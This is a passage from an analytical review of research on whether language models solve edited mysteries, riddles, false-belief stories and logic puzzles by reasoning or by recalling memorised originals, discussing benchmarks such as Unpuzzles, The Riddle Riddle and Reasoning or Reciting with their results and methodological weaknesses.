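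Removing the title page would not solve the problem either. A family legend about a monstrous dog, a death on Dartmoor and a missing boot are enough to identify the novel. A model that recognises the book can recall that the murderer is the naturalist who lives on the moor, and then only has to find his new name. Gupta reports no test of whether the models recognised the altered books, so *WHODUNIT* can't show how well they would have done had the plots been unfamiliar.

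The "famous" names are also a doubtful test of Gupta's suggestion that models benefit from familiar names, because hardly anybody would find them familiar. In the Harry Potter version of *The Hound*, Sherlock Holmes becomes "Platform Beasts", and the culprit in *A Study in Scarlet* is "Dungbomb Secrets". The software seems to have picked any capitalised word associated with the Harry Potter books.

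*WHODUNIT* has a more basic weakness. Gupta gave the models the story and doesn't describe cutting the solution, so a model could find the culprit by reading the chapter in which the detective names him, which requires neither memory nor deduction. This would work equally well with new names, which may be why changing them made so little difference. The answer key can also be debatable. It lists John Straker as the culprit in "Silver Blaze", although Holmes reveals that a racehorse Straker trained killed him in self-defence.

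*PRISON* (2025), a study of criminal behaviour in language models, used a more thorough method that combined a structure-preserving rewrite with a recognition probe. GPT-4o rewrote 60 crime scenarios with new times, places, identities and settings, but kept the central conflict, the logic of the crime and the main turns of the plot. The researchers then tried three families of prompts to get models to name the original, and accepted a scenario only if none led to a confident and correct identification. The same check would have exposed the title pages left in Gupta's altered texts. A model's failure to name the source makes recall less likely but doesn't rule it out.

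### Inserting a contradiction

Renaming characters doesn't change the right answer, but changing the plot can create a new one that no retelling of the original contains. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025) do this in *Finding Flawed Fictions* by adding continuity errors to old stories. A continuity error is a plot hole in which one statement contradicts what the rest of the story has established. The standard example in philosophy is Dr Watson's war wound, which is in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories.

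Suppose a fairy tale establishes early on that the prince can't swim. The method works as follows:

1. GPT-4o divides the story into three acts and lists the facts established in the first, including the one about swimming.
2. It rates how much each fact matters to the later acts on a four-point scale. Only facts with the middle two ratings remain, because changing a trivial fact has no effect and changing a fundamental one makes nonsense of the story.
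3. GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the whole story as if the fact were false, so that the prince swims throughout.
4. The program joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third. The prince now can't swim in act one but crosses a lake in act three.
5. GPT-4o looks at the changed lines and judges five times whether they create a contradiction. The story stays in if it finds one at least four times.
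6. At least three people check the result, and the majority decides.

About 70% of the roughly 300 edited stories passed the last step. The benchmark combines 207 of them with 207 unedited stories, averaging 731 words. A second set has 200 stories averaging about 2,700 words. The models had to decide whether a story contained an error and, if so, point to one sentence that established a fact and another that contradicted it. The table shows both scores as percentages for some of the models.

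| | Short: error or not | Short: error located | Long: error or not | Long: error located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no error" | 50 | 50 | 51 | 51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 38 | 53 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 64 | 58 | 56 | 42 |
| o1, medium effort | 70 | 65 | 61 | 53 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76 | 67 | 56 | 35 |
| English students | 76 | 68 | not tested | not tested |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet roughly matched the nine students on the short stories, but on the longer ones it scored lower at locating errors than a program that never reports any. Longer reasoning rarely helped. When Ahuja and colleagues raised o3-mini's effort from low to high, its location score on short stories fell from 52% to 47%. Models often reported errors that weren't there because they mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscounted who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale. In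 one story, a character promised not to try any suit more than once and then tried on several suits, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reported as a contradiction. All of these models were released by early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Ahuja and colleagues describe the benchmark as robust to contamination because the edited stories were not in any model's training data. But the originals were on Project Gutenberg. A model that has memorised the original could report an error because the prince never swims in that version, without comparing the two acts. On the unedited stories, recognising the text would favour the answer "no error", which is also correct. Recall could therefore raise scores on both edited and unedited stories. The weak results suggest that recall didn't help these models much, but a stronger model with a better memory might gain more.

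The main results use only unedited stories as the error-free half, but the third step already produces material for a better control. In the fully rewritten story the prince swims from beginning to end, so it departs from the published tale but doesn't contradict itself. A model would wrongly report an error if it compared the story with its memory of the tale instead of checking whether the story is consistent.

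### Giving a famous story a different culprit

Changing the culprit in a detective story would be an even more direct test. An editor could rewrite *The Hound of the Baskervilles* so that the evidence convicts Barrymore, the butler, and cut the solution. The model's answer would then show whether it was following the text or remembering the original, in which the naturalist Stapleton is guilty.

There seems to be no published test of this kind on a famous mystery. *WHODUNIT* renames the culprit without changing who did it, and the method of Ahuja and colleagues deliberately leaves the most important facts unchanged. Zou and Xu (2026), in *WORTH Benchmark*, plan a similar test. They intend to change a mystery's key evidence so that the correct answer changes but the story stays coherent, and then check whether models' answers change too. They haven't run this test yet, and they plan to use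 new stories, so it would show whether a model responds to evidence but not whether it still does so when it remembers a different solution.

One reason for the gap may be the amount of work involved. Changing a single word can reverse the answer to a riddle, but a good mystery spreads its evidence over many scenes and gives the innocent characters alibis. An editor who made Barrymore the culprit would have to remove whatever clears him and plant new clues, without creating the kind of contradiction that Ahuja and colleagues insert on purpose. Human readers who don't know the original would then have to confirm that the new solution is the best one. Otherwise, a model that named the old culprit might be judging the remaining evidence correctly.

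### Obscure and newly written mysteries

The alternative is to use a story whose solution the model has probably never seen. An early example, *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2023), uses 191 puzzles from the website 5 Minute Mystery, averaging 1,200 words each. People solved 47% of them on average, and the best solvers more than 80%. GPT-4 solved 38%, and GPT-3 models solved 28%, which is barely better than guessing.

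The gap between GPT-4's 38% and the 83.5% that GPT-4 Turbo scored on *WHODUNIT* can't simply be attributed to memory, because GPT-4 had to solve the five-minute mysteries without seeing the solutions, whereas Gupta's models could apparently read the solutions to the stories they were given. The five-minute mysteries are obscure, but they were on the open web, as Leelawat and Griffin point out, so some may have been in the training data. GPT-4's low score suggests that it had not learned many of the answers, but a high score by a newer model would be harder to interpret.

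Leelawat and Griffin looked for material that had stayed offline. They adapted eleven cases, with 37 questions, from *Watson & Holmes*, a board game whose publisher sells the cases only on paper because each can be played just once. After the introduction and after each new piece of evidence, players wrote answers in their own words, and GPT-4.1 marked them from 0 to 3. It gave the same mark as human graders 87% of the time, about as often as the graders agreed with one another. The overall score rewards solving a case early as well as correctly.

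Five computer science students averaged 1.43, and the best scored 1.80. GPT-4o scored 1.10, GPT-5 2.10 and o3-pro 2.14. Leelawat and Griffin estimate that GPT-5 would beat 98% of people, though with so few players and questions, the lower end of their 95% interval is 86%. This is good evidence that the improvement since *True Detective* isn't just due to remembered solutions.

GPT-5 was ahead of the average student after the introduction, before most of the evidence had appeared. Leelawat and Griffin link this to skill at generalising from experience. A model that had seen leaked solutions, perhaps in a player's review, would also start ahead. But GPT-5's lead grew in the middle of the cases as evidence arrived, which recall of the solution alone wouldn't explain.

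Zou and Xu had new mysteries written to test models. Their pilot uses two stories in Chinese, set in the same fictional world. The models had to select the important sentences and name everyone involved in the killing. In the second story, one culprit limps on his left leg but holds his crutch under his left arm, while a person with a real injury would normally use the other side. The models selected that sentence in only 6 of 37 usable runs. In 31 of the 37, models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 accused the same three innocent characters, sometimes along with others. In 25 runs, the models selected a sentence that cast suspicion on somebody, but they never selected the alibi in the sentence before it.

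Zou and Xu had released the second story as an online game only nine days before testing began, so memory is very unlikely to explain this agreement. They attribute it to misleading clues that the author planted. The wording of the question probably also contributed. It asked who had taken part in the homicide without specifying which death it meant, a problem that Zou and Xu acknowledge. The second story also recounts the murder from the first, and two of the three accused, the narrator's father and Director Huang, were guilty of that murder.

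The result also applies to tests that give *The Hound of the Baskervilles* a new murderer. If several models all named the naturalist, who is the murderer in the original, that wouldn't be enough to show that they remembered the book, because models can agree on a wrong suspect in a story that none of them has read. The tester would also need to show that models don't name the naturalist when the source of the edited text is well hidden.

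## Changing the detail that decides a famous puzzle

A riddle is much easier to edit than a detective story. In one popular riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and still leaves on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse's name. Changing his departure to Monday removes the trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. A model that still brings up the horse is probably recalling the original answer.

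Recall and reasoning lead to the same answer on the original riddle, but to different answers after an edit that changes the answer, like this one. The edit usually makes the problem easier too, so greater difficulty can't explain a fall in accuracy. A model that still suggests the horse is called Friday has learned this riddle or others like it, since hardly anybody who had never heard a riddle would suggest that, although the model may also have taken the edit for a typing error.

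### Early edits to false-belief tests

Psychologists use false-belief tests to find out whether children understand that other people can believe things that aren't true. In one version, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam finds the bag, can't see inside it and reads the label, so she should believe it contains chocolate. The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave such stories to GPT-3.5 and concluded that it did about as well as a nine-year-old.

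In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) changed the stories so that Sam no longer had reason to believe the label. GPT-3.5 then had to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Version of the story | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam can't read | 98% |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | 97% |
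| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John returns, he should look for the cat in the basket. Ullman changed "in" to "on", so that the cat sat in plain view on top of the box, and had John look around the room. GPT-3.5 still gave a 97% probability that John thought the cat was on the basket. Ullman argued that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average score. A machine that knows the answers to a hundred simple multiplications but fails completely on 213 × 261 hasn't learned to multiply.

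The results depended on tiny details of the prompt. With the transparent bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn when completing a sentence about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had originally reported that it favoured chocolate, and traced that result to an accidental double space.

Later work suggests that recall was only part of the problem. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) altered the transparent-container story in small steps to test different explanations for the failures. They found that models often missed the common-sense inference that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, reports that many of the errors disappear when the story spells out such implications.

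A model can read the edit correctly and still miss its consequence. The popcorn story is also a poor way to detect recall, because "chocolate" is both the familiar answer and the word on the label. A careless reader who had never heard of the test might give the same answer, but careless reading alone would not lead anyone to answer that a horse is called Friday.

### Ninety-seven puzzles made easy

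Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, applied the method to logic puzzles in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They collected 97 well-known puzzles and changed each one slightly so that the answer became obvious. They call the easy versions "unpuzzles".

One of the originals concerns 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They can't, and the proof uses the remainders when the three numbers are divided by three. Each meeting lowers two of the numbers by one and raises the other by two. Raising a number by two changes its remainder in the same way as lowering it by one, so all three remainders shift together. They begin as 1, 0 and 2, and therefore always differ. But if all the chameleons were one colour, the other two numbers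 would both be zero and have the same remainder.

The edited version starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Every purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon.

Four people marked the answers by hand. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 | 61.9 |
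| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 | 55.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.4 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.9 | 27.8 | 36.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 93.8 | 62.9 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 | 28.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (thinking) | 87.6 | 59.8 | 27.8 |
| o1 (thinking) | 86.7 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| o3 (thinking) | 87.6 | 74.2 | 13.4 |

Malek and colleagues write that the gaps range from 9.1 points for o3 to 54 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the gaps calculated from their own scores are 13.4 and 61.9. In the same sentence, they say the models did better on the easy versions, which is clearly a mistake.

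These gaps overstate how often a typical edit would fool a model, because the team chose items that models got right before the edit and wrong after it, which almost guarantees a large gap. The team told editors to pick puzzles that language models could already solve. After each edit, the editors had to check that large models still gave the old answer or used the old solution, and try again if not.

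The selection may also make newer models look better than they are. If an editor kept an item because an older Gemini model failed it, o3 might still answer it correctly. The instructions don't specify which models the editors had to use, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop from 62 points to 13 reflects better reasoning.

### Context corruption

The wrong answers are better evidence of recall than the gap. Malek and colleagues looked for "context corruption", meaning material wrongly carried over from the original puzzle or its solution, such as an assumption or a step that no longer applied. In the most extreme cases, which they call "delirium", the model's wrong answer repeated nearly all of the old solution.

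Their example of delirium uses the Linda problem, a classic from the psychology of judgement. In the original, readers learn that Linda is a philosophy graduate with a history of political activism, and must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The right answer is a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the edited version, readers are told that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and must decide whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or active in the feminist movement. OpenAI's o1 wrongly chose the bank teller and explained at length why people get the original problem wrong.

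The first two columns of the table give the number of answers out of 97. The last column gives the share of each model's wrong answers that contained corrupted material, calculated from these counts and the accuracy scores.

| Model | Answers with context corruption | Delirium | Share of wrong answers with corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 40 | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 31 | 81% |
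| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63 | 26 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 36 | 87% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 25 | 84% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 14 | 74% |
| o1 | 38 | 22 | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 20 | 83% |

The stronger models made fewer mistakes than the weaker ones, but the original puzzle turned up in about the same share of their mistakes. The researchers left out o3 and DeepSeek R1, which often gave only a final answer. When these two models were wrong, they usually gave the answer to the original puzzle.

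A correct answer to an edited puzzle doesn't guarantee that the model reasoned from the new facts. GPT-4o got only 19 of the easy versions right, and 13 of those answers contained leftovers from the original. With the edited chameleons, o1 correctly answered that they could all become the same colour, but it missed that the purple and yellow ones could simply pair off. It went through the old proof about remainders, found that the proof no longer ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one must be possible. That doesn't follow, because an outcome can pass this one check and still be impossible.

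The team also tested whether models could handle the easy logic without the familiar wording. For 64 of the easy versions, they had a model write a new story with the same logic and answer. In one story, the chameleons became football fans who switch to a third club whenever supporters of two different clubs meet. All nine models scored 5 to 19 points higher on the new stories than on the familiar ones, so the familiar wording must have caused some of their errors.

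This comparison also has a selection problem. The team kept familiar versions only if models got them wrong, but kept a new story only if the model that wrote it then solved it, and tried again if it failed. This difference in selection probably accounts for some of the 5 to 19 points.

### The same riddles given to people

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick, as in the cowboy example. They didn't report choosing edits because they fooled models. Nine models answered all 60 riddles ten times each, with a one-sentence explanation. At Princeton, 100 adults each answered three of the originals and three of the edited riddles, without time pressure.

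| | Originals completed almost word for word | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on edited riddles | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 17.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 22.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 23.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 38.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
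| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |
| People | not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% | −30.0 |

On average, the models scored 84.9% on the original riddles and 50.7% on the edited ones, while people scored higher on the edited ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the originals and the lowest on the edited versions.

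The researchers also classified each answer as literal or "inventive", meaning it relied on a trick such as a pun or an unusual reading. On the edited riddles, 90.8% of the models' errors were inventive. People's errors were less one-sided, and 57.6% of their mistakes on the originals came from taking the question literally when it needed a trick. People gave inventive answers to 63.3% of the originals but only 11.6% of the edited riddles, while the models' share fell from 82.7% on the originals to 49.7% on the edited riddles. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception among the models, giving inventive answers to only about 3% of the edited riddles.

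A model that makes an inventive error may not be recalling a particular answer. It might have learned that questions ending in "How is that possible?" usually involve a trick, and made up a new one. That habit also comes from training, but it is closer to recalling a solution pattern than to recalling that the horse is called Friday. The classification groups both kinds of error together.

Some of the edited riddles are also strange enough that a sensible person might look for a catch. One asks how a boat full of people can have more than one person on board. Another asks what has keys and can open locks, and the expected answer is a locksmith or somebody else with keys. A third, based on a joke about spelling the word "that" without any Rs, asks for a spelling without any Ts. The answer key lists it as a literal question, although the preferred answer still depends on the joke.

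To allow for this, Fascendini and colleagues accepted logically valid alternative answers. In the cowboy riddle they used, he arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday. A model could get credit for answering that Sunday is the horse's name and Monday is the day he leaves. This scoring therefore counted some recalled answers as correct, and the gap between the two versions was larger when only the main answer was accepted. Odd wording can't explain most of the gap either, since people and Gemini 3.1 Pro found acceptable answers to more than 80% of the edited riddles.

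Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, dealt with ambiguity earlier in the process. They made 149 answer-changing variants of 25 classic puzzles, and reworded a variant whenever a model found an unintended but logically valid answer. They also rewrote 43 of the more open-ended variants to limit the possible answers, for example by offering a choice of three. The best of their 11 models scored almost perfectly on the originals but much lower on the variants. Among five open models, the highest scorer, Qwen 2.5 7B, gave 74 correct answers, which is at most half. These models are small and now old, but the pattern matches the other studies.

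The comparison with people has a more serious weakness, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight human answers where the participant already knew the riddle. Most of the remaining participants had no old answer to recall, so they couldn't make the mistake the edit is designed to provoke. A fairer comparison would use people who know the riddles by heart. They might do worse than 80.5%, especially if they read quickly. Psychologists have long known that people apply a familiar method to a problem that no longer needs it, a tendency called the Einstellung effect.

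### When knowing a riddle hurts

The strongest evidence for recall in *The Riddle Riddle* comes from a recognition probe. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word. They chose 40% because a shorter opening often didn't identify the riddle, and a longer one left little to complete except the stock question at the end. They scored how much of the true text the model reproduced in the right order from 0 to 1, and counted 0.8 or more as almost word for word.

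The table above shows that models varied widely on this test. All nine could complete the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears, but none could complete some of the others. Models that completed more riddles also scored higher on the originals, with a rank correlation of 0.88. This is weak evidence on its own, because a larger model may both remember more text and reason better.

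To deal with this, Fascendini and colleagues compared riddles within models, using a statistical method that allows for differences in models' overall ability and riddles' difficulty. The better a model remembered a riddle's text, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the edited twin. For each standard deviation of extra memory, the odds of a correct answer were multiplied by 1.43 on the original and by 0.76 on the twin. A model with average accuracy would go from about 85% to 89% correct on the original and from about 51% to 44% on the twin.

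We would expect this reversal if models were answering from recall, and most other explanations don't predict it. A confusing riddle, or one about an unfamiliar subject, should lower accuracy on both versions. If models did badly on the edited riddles only because the questions were odd, whether they remembered the original text should make no difference.

The effect is modest, though, and can't account for the whole average gap of 34 points. One reason may be that the probe measures memory of wording. The tests on copyrighted novels showed that a model can know what happens in a text without being able to quote it, and the same is presumably true of riddles. Qwen3.5 could complete only one of the 30 riddles almost word for word but still lost 23 points.

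A model that has memorized a riddle also doesn't necessarily give the old answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both completed 43% of the riddles almost word for word, yet Gemini had the smallest accuracy gap of the nine models and Claude had the largest. Evidently, Gemini could recall the originals and usually detected the changes. A tester who used only the completion probe would have judged the two models equally contaminated and missed this difference.

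### Corpses on the trolley track

Informal collections of edited puzzles have circulated for some time. One of the larger ones, *Misguided Attention* by the GitHub user cpldcpu (2024), covers riddles, paradoxes and ethical dilemmas.

The best-known item changes the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the edited version, the five people are already dead, so diverting the trolley would kill the only living person and save nobody. In late 2024, cpldcpu noted that only GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo had solved it.

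An edited dilemma is harder to score than an edited riddle. Philosophers disagree about the original trolley problem, but the edited version has an easy answer, which a model could give by accident. If the model had learned the argument that actively killing one person is wrong even to save five, it might refuse to pull the lever without noticing that the five were dead. The tester therefore has to read the model's explanation. Weighing one life against five would be a clear sign of recall, whatever the model decided.

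Another item puts a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. In the original thought experiment, whether the cat dies depends on the decay of a radioactive atom, and a popular answer is that the cat has a 50% chance of being alive. Here the chance is zero, because the cat was dead when it went in. cpldcpu found that no model got this right consistently without extra hints.

The collection also has an edited version of the puzzle about the farmer with the wolf, the goat and the cabbage. In this version the farmer only has to get the goat across the river, which takes one crossing. According to cpldcpu, every model tested gave the long solution to the original puzzle. This failure is less clear-cut than the other two, because the long solution also starts with the goat and does get it across. The extra crossings show that the model was following the original puzzle, but a marker looking only for a mistake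 might not find one.

A few of the edits make the puzzle impossible. With just a 6-litre and a 12-litre jug to measure with, a person can obtain only multiples of six litres, so they can't measure exactly four. No model had responded properly to that request. Such items test something slightly different, because a model that works through the problem instead of relying on memory can still fail if it doesn't answer that the task is impossible.

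### Thinking mode and current models

Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the responses in *The Riddle Riddle* used thinking mode, so their figures describe how models answer immediately, in a sentence or two. A model that writes out its reasoning first has more chances to notice that Friday has been changed to Monday.

It isn't entirely clear that this holds for the Gemini models. The researchers describe turning thinking off only for Qwen3.5, and they ran the other models with default settings. Malek and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Pro as a thinking model. If Gemini 3.1 Pro did some hidden reasoning by default, that might help explain its small gap, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a 47-point gap under the same conditions.

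Scores on the *Unpuzzles* items suggest that thinking narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The four thinking models had gaps of 13 to 31 points, compared with 29 to 62 for the other six. But the thinking models were also mostly newer or stronger, so their smaller gaps may not be due to thinking alone.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, made a cleaner one by running the same Claude model with thinking on and off. They wrote new false-belief stories using seven of Ullman's types of edit, because newer models might have seen his published stories in training. Each type had two questions. An answer earned full marks for a correct result with correct reasoning, and half marks if the reasoning came close or the model corrected itself when asked to explain.

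With thinking on, Claude got full marks on ten of the fourteen questions. With thinking off, it averaged 70% on the same ten. One of its mistakes was on a question about Jake, who puts toys in a shoe box and then labels it "nike shoes". Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and called this a classic example of how a label can influence belief. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and pointed out that Jake had put the toys there himself, so it was able to draw the right conclusion even though it had started with the familiar one.

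Both versions of Claude scored zero on the other four questions, which used transparent containers or changed "in" to "on" so that a person returning to the room could see where the object was. DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini also scored zero on all four, and GPT-5 earned only half marks on the two about transparent containers. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. In its reasoning summary, Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

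de Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to the difficulty of picturing the scene, and argue against the idea that the models were simply repeating a learned pattern. Their own example fits recall at least as well, since the model named the test before giving its standard answer. But the expected answer is also less certain than with the cowboy. Adu might well turn first to the place where he left the flower and only then see it on the suitcase. When almost every model fails the same item, the item may be partly at fault.

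Results for more recent models are scarce. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), an informal test from May, gave 94 short prompts, including modified riddles, to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Only a "handful" of the prompts separated the models. The models may have solved nearly all the prompts, but any that all four failed wouldn't separate them either. The set also mixes modified riddles with other kinds of trick question.

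For models that answer without thinking, the best recent estimate of the effect is the average gap of 34 points in *The Riddle Riddle*, where gaps ranged from 10 to 63 points. For thinking models, the most extensive figures are the gaps of 13 to 31 points on *Unpuzzles*, which date from 2025 and come from items chosen to fool models. Thinking probably also reduces the effect in models from late 2026, but there is no good measurement of how much remains.

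Rerunning the old collections on those models would only partly settle the question. Ullman's stories have been public since early 2023 and the trolley with five dead people since 2024, along with explanations of what models get wrong. A new model may have learned that the cat in the edited version is already dead, and could then pass that puzzle by recall too. A tester would need to write fresh edits, like those de Haan and colleagues wrote for the false-belief stories, and keep them private until the test was over.

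## Keeping the logic of a puzzle and changing its story or rules

A tester can also change a puzzle's story, names, numbers or one of its rules while keeping the method of solving it. Remembering the old wording or answer then no longer helps, but remembering the method does, as with the river puzzle about a fox, a hen and a sack of grain. A new story can also help a model by removing a misleading memory, as happened when models solved more of the simplified logic puzzles in unfamiliar settings. A program can make many of these changes, so testers don't run out of unseen puzzles.

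### Changing one rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) established the approach used in this research. It took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed one assumption in each. In these "counterfactual" tasks, chess began with the knights and bishops swapped, a programming language numbered list items from one instead of zero, and a melody moved to another key. A model should do worse on these than on the ordinary tasks if it relies on familiar cases, but about as well if it has a general method.

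Addition is the simplest example. In base 10, 27 + 35 = 62. In base 9, each column carries at nine, so 7 + 5 makes one nine with three left over, and the sum is 63. Anyone who understands carrying can work out both sums.

A model might get the second sum wrong because it overlooked the instruction and stayed in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question that depends on the same changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 38 is 40, so a model that answers 39 is still counting in base 10. The table gives results for a March 2023 version of GPT-4, prompted to think step by step.

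| Task | Change | Accuracy, ordinary rule | Accuracy, changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out the result of a program | Lists start at 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |
| Give the coordinates of three objects | Compass directions rotated by 180° | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

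The last row shows why the check is useful. GPT-4 could always state the new directions when asked directly, but it placed all three objects correctly only 9% of the time, so it could repeat the rule but not reliably apply it.

GPT-4 also did better with changed rules that are common in the real world. Without the step-by-step instruction, it scored 82.3% in base 8, which programmers use, and 23.4% in base 9, which hardly anybody uses. Difficulty is a poor explanation for this gap, since base 9 is closer to base 10. GPT-4 likewise did better in base 16, which programmers also use, than in base 11.

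The low scores still understate what GPT-4 could do. When given 16 worked examples, its accuracy rose from 38.6% to 88.4% in base 9 and reached 99.9% in base 8. It evidently had a more general method of addition than the one it used when given only the instruction.

A changed rule can also make a task harder. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average, and that a musician might transpose a melody by first recalling it in the usual key and then shifting every note. They conclude that reasoning and reciting "can co-exist in a continuum". The scores are now out of date, but later researchers kept the basic design of comparing a familiar task with an altered version.

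### Puzzles that a program can write

Wu and colleagues couldn't check how much base-9 arithmetic was in GPT-4's training data. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by training models on puzzles they had generated, so they knew which ones each model had been trained on.

They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one, Oliver says that he is a knight and Jacob is a knave. Jacob says that Oliver is a knight if and only if Jacob is a knight, meaning they are the same type. If Oliver were a knave, Jacob couldn't be a knight, because his statement would be false, and he couldn't be a knave, because it would be true. So Oliver must be a knight, which makes his statement true and Jacob a knave. Jacob's statement is then false, as a knave's must be.

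To build a puzzle, a program gives each person a random statement that joins claims about who is lying with words such as "and", "or" and "if". It then tries every combination of knights and knaves, and keeps the puzzle only if exactly one combination fits. To alter a puzzle, the program replaces one statement, or one claim within a statement, and looks for a version with a single, different solution. For example, if Oliver instead says that he and Jacob are both knights, the new solution is that both are knights. This is an answer-changing edit, but a program can make thousands of them. The program can also keep the logic and change the people's names, the order of their statements or the labels, so that knights and knaves become saints and sinners.

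Xie and colleagues define a memorisation score as

share of puzzles solved × share of those solved puzzles that the model fails after alteration.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles and still solves 36 of those 90 once they are altered. It fails the other 54, or 60% of the 90, so its score is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

A model that reasons and has memorised nothing can still score above zero, because random slips will make it solve some puzzles and then fail the altered versions. If it has a 50% chance of solving any puzzle, it will score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average, which is the most that random slips can produce if the altered puzzles are equally hard. A clearly higher score is therefore good evidence of memory.

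Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, training the finished models further on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size from two people to eight. GPT-4o mini reached almost perfect accuracy on the easier training puzzles. On training puzzles with eight people, memorisation scores were around 0.5, twice what random mistakes could explain.

Memorisation scores were higher still when the researchers swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth. Accuracy fell almost to zero, and Llama's memorisation score reached about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models had a general bias towards treating knights as honest. If so, this result comes less from memory of particular puzzles than from a bias acquired in earlier training.

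The same fine-tuning also made the models better at puzzles they had never seen. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with answers but no worked solutions, GPT-4o mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Each puzzle has 256 possible answers, so guessing can't explain the improvement. Llama improved even when every training answer contained at least one mistake, which rules out recall of correct answers as the cause. GPT-4o mini didn't, but it did improve when no more than half of the training answers were wrong.

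As training went on, Llama's memorisation score rose, while the share of solved puzzles that it failed after alteration fell. Both can happen because the score multiplies that share by the share of training puzzles solved. A model that solves 40% of its training puzzles and fails 80% of those after alteration scores 0.32, while a model that solves all of them and fails half after alteration scores 0.5.

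A model can memorize a puzzle and still be able to solve others like it, so it is hard to tell whether it used memory or reasoning on a particular item. Xie and colleagues trained a classifier to predict which three-person puzzles a model would still solve after an alteration, using the text of the puzzle, the solution and the model's response. Its accuracy was between 0.63 and 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

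### New vocabulary for the Einstein and Zebra puzzles

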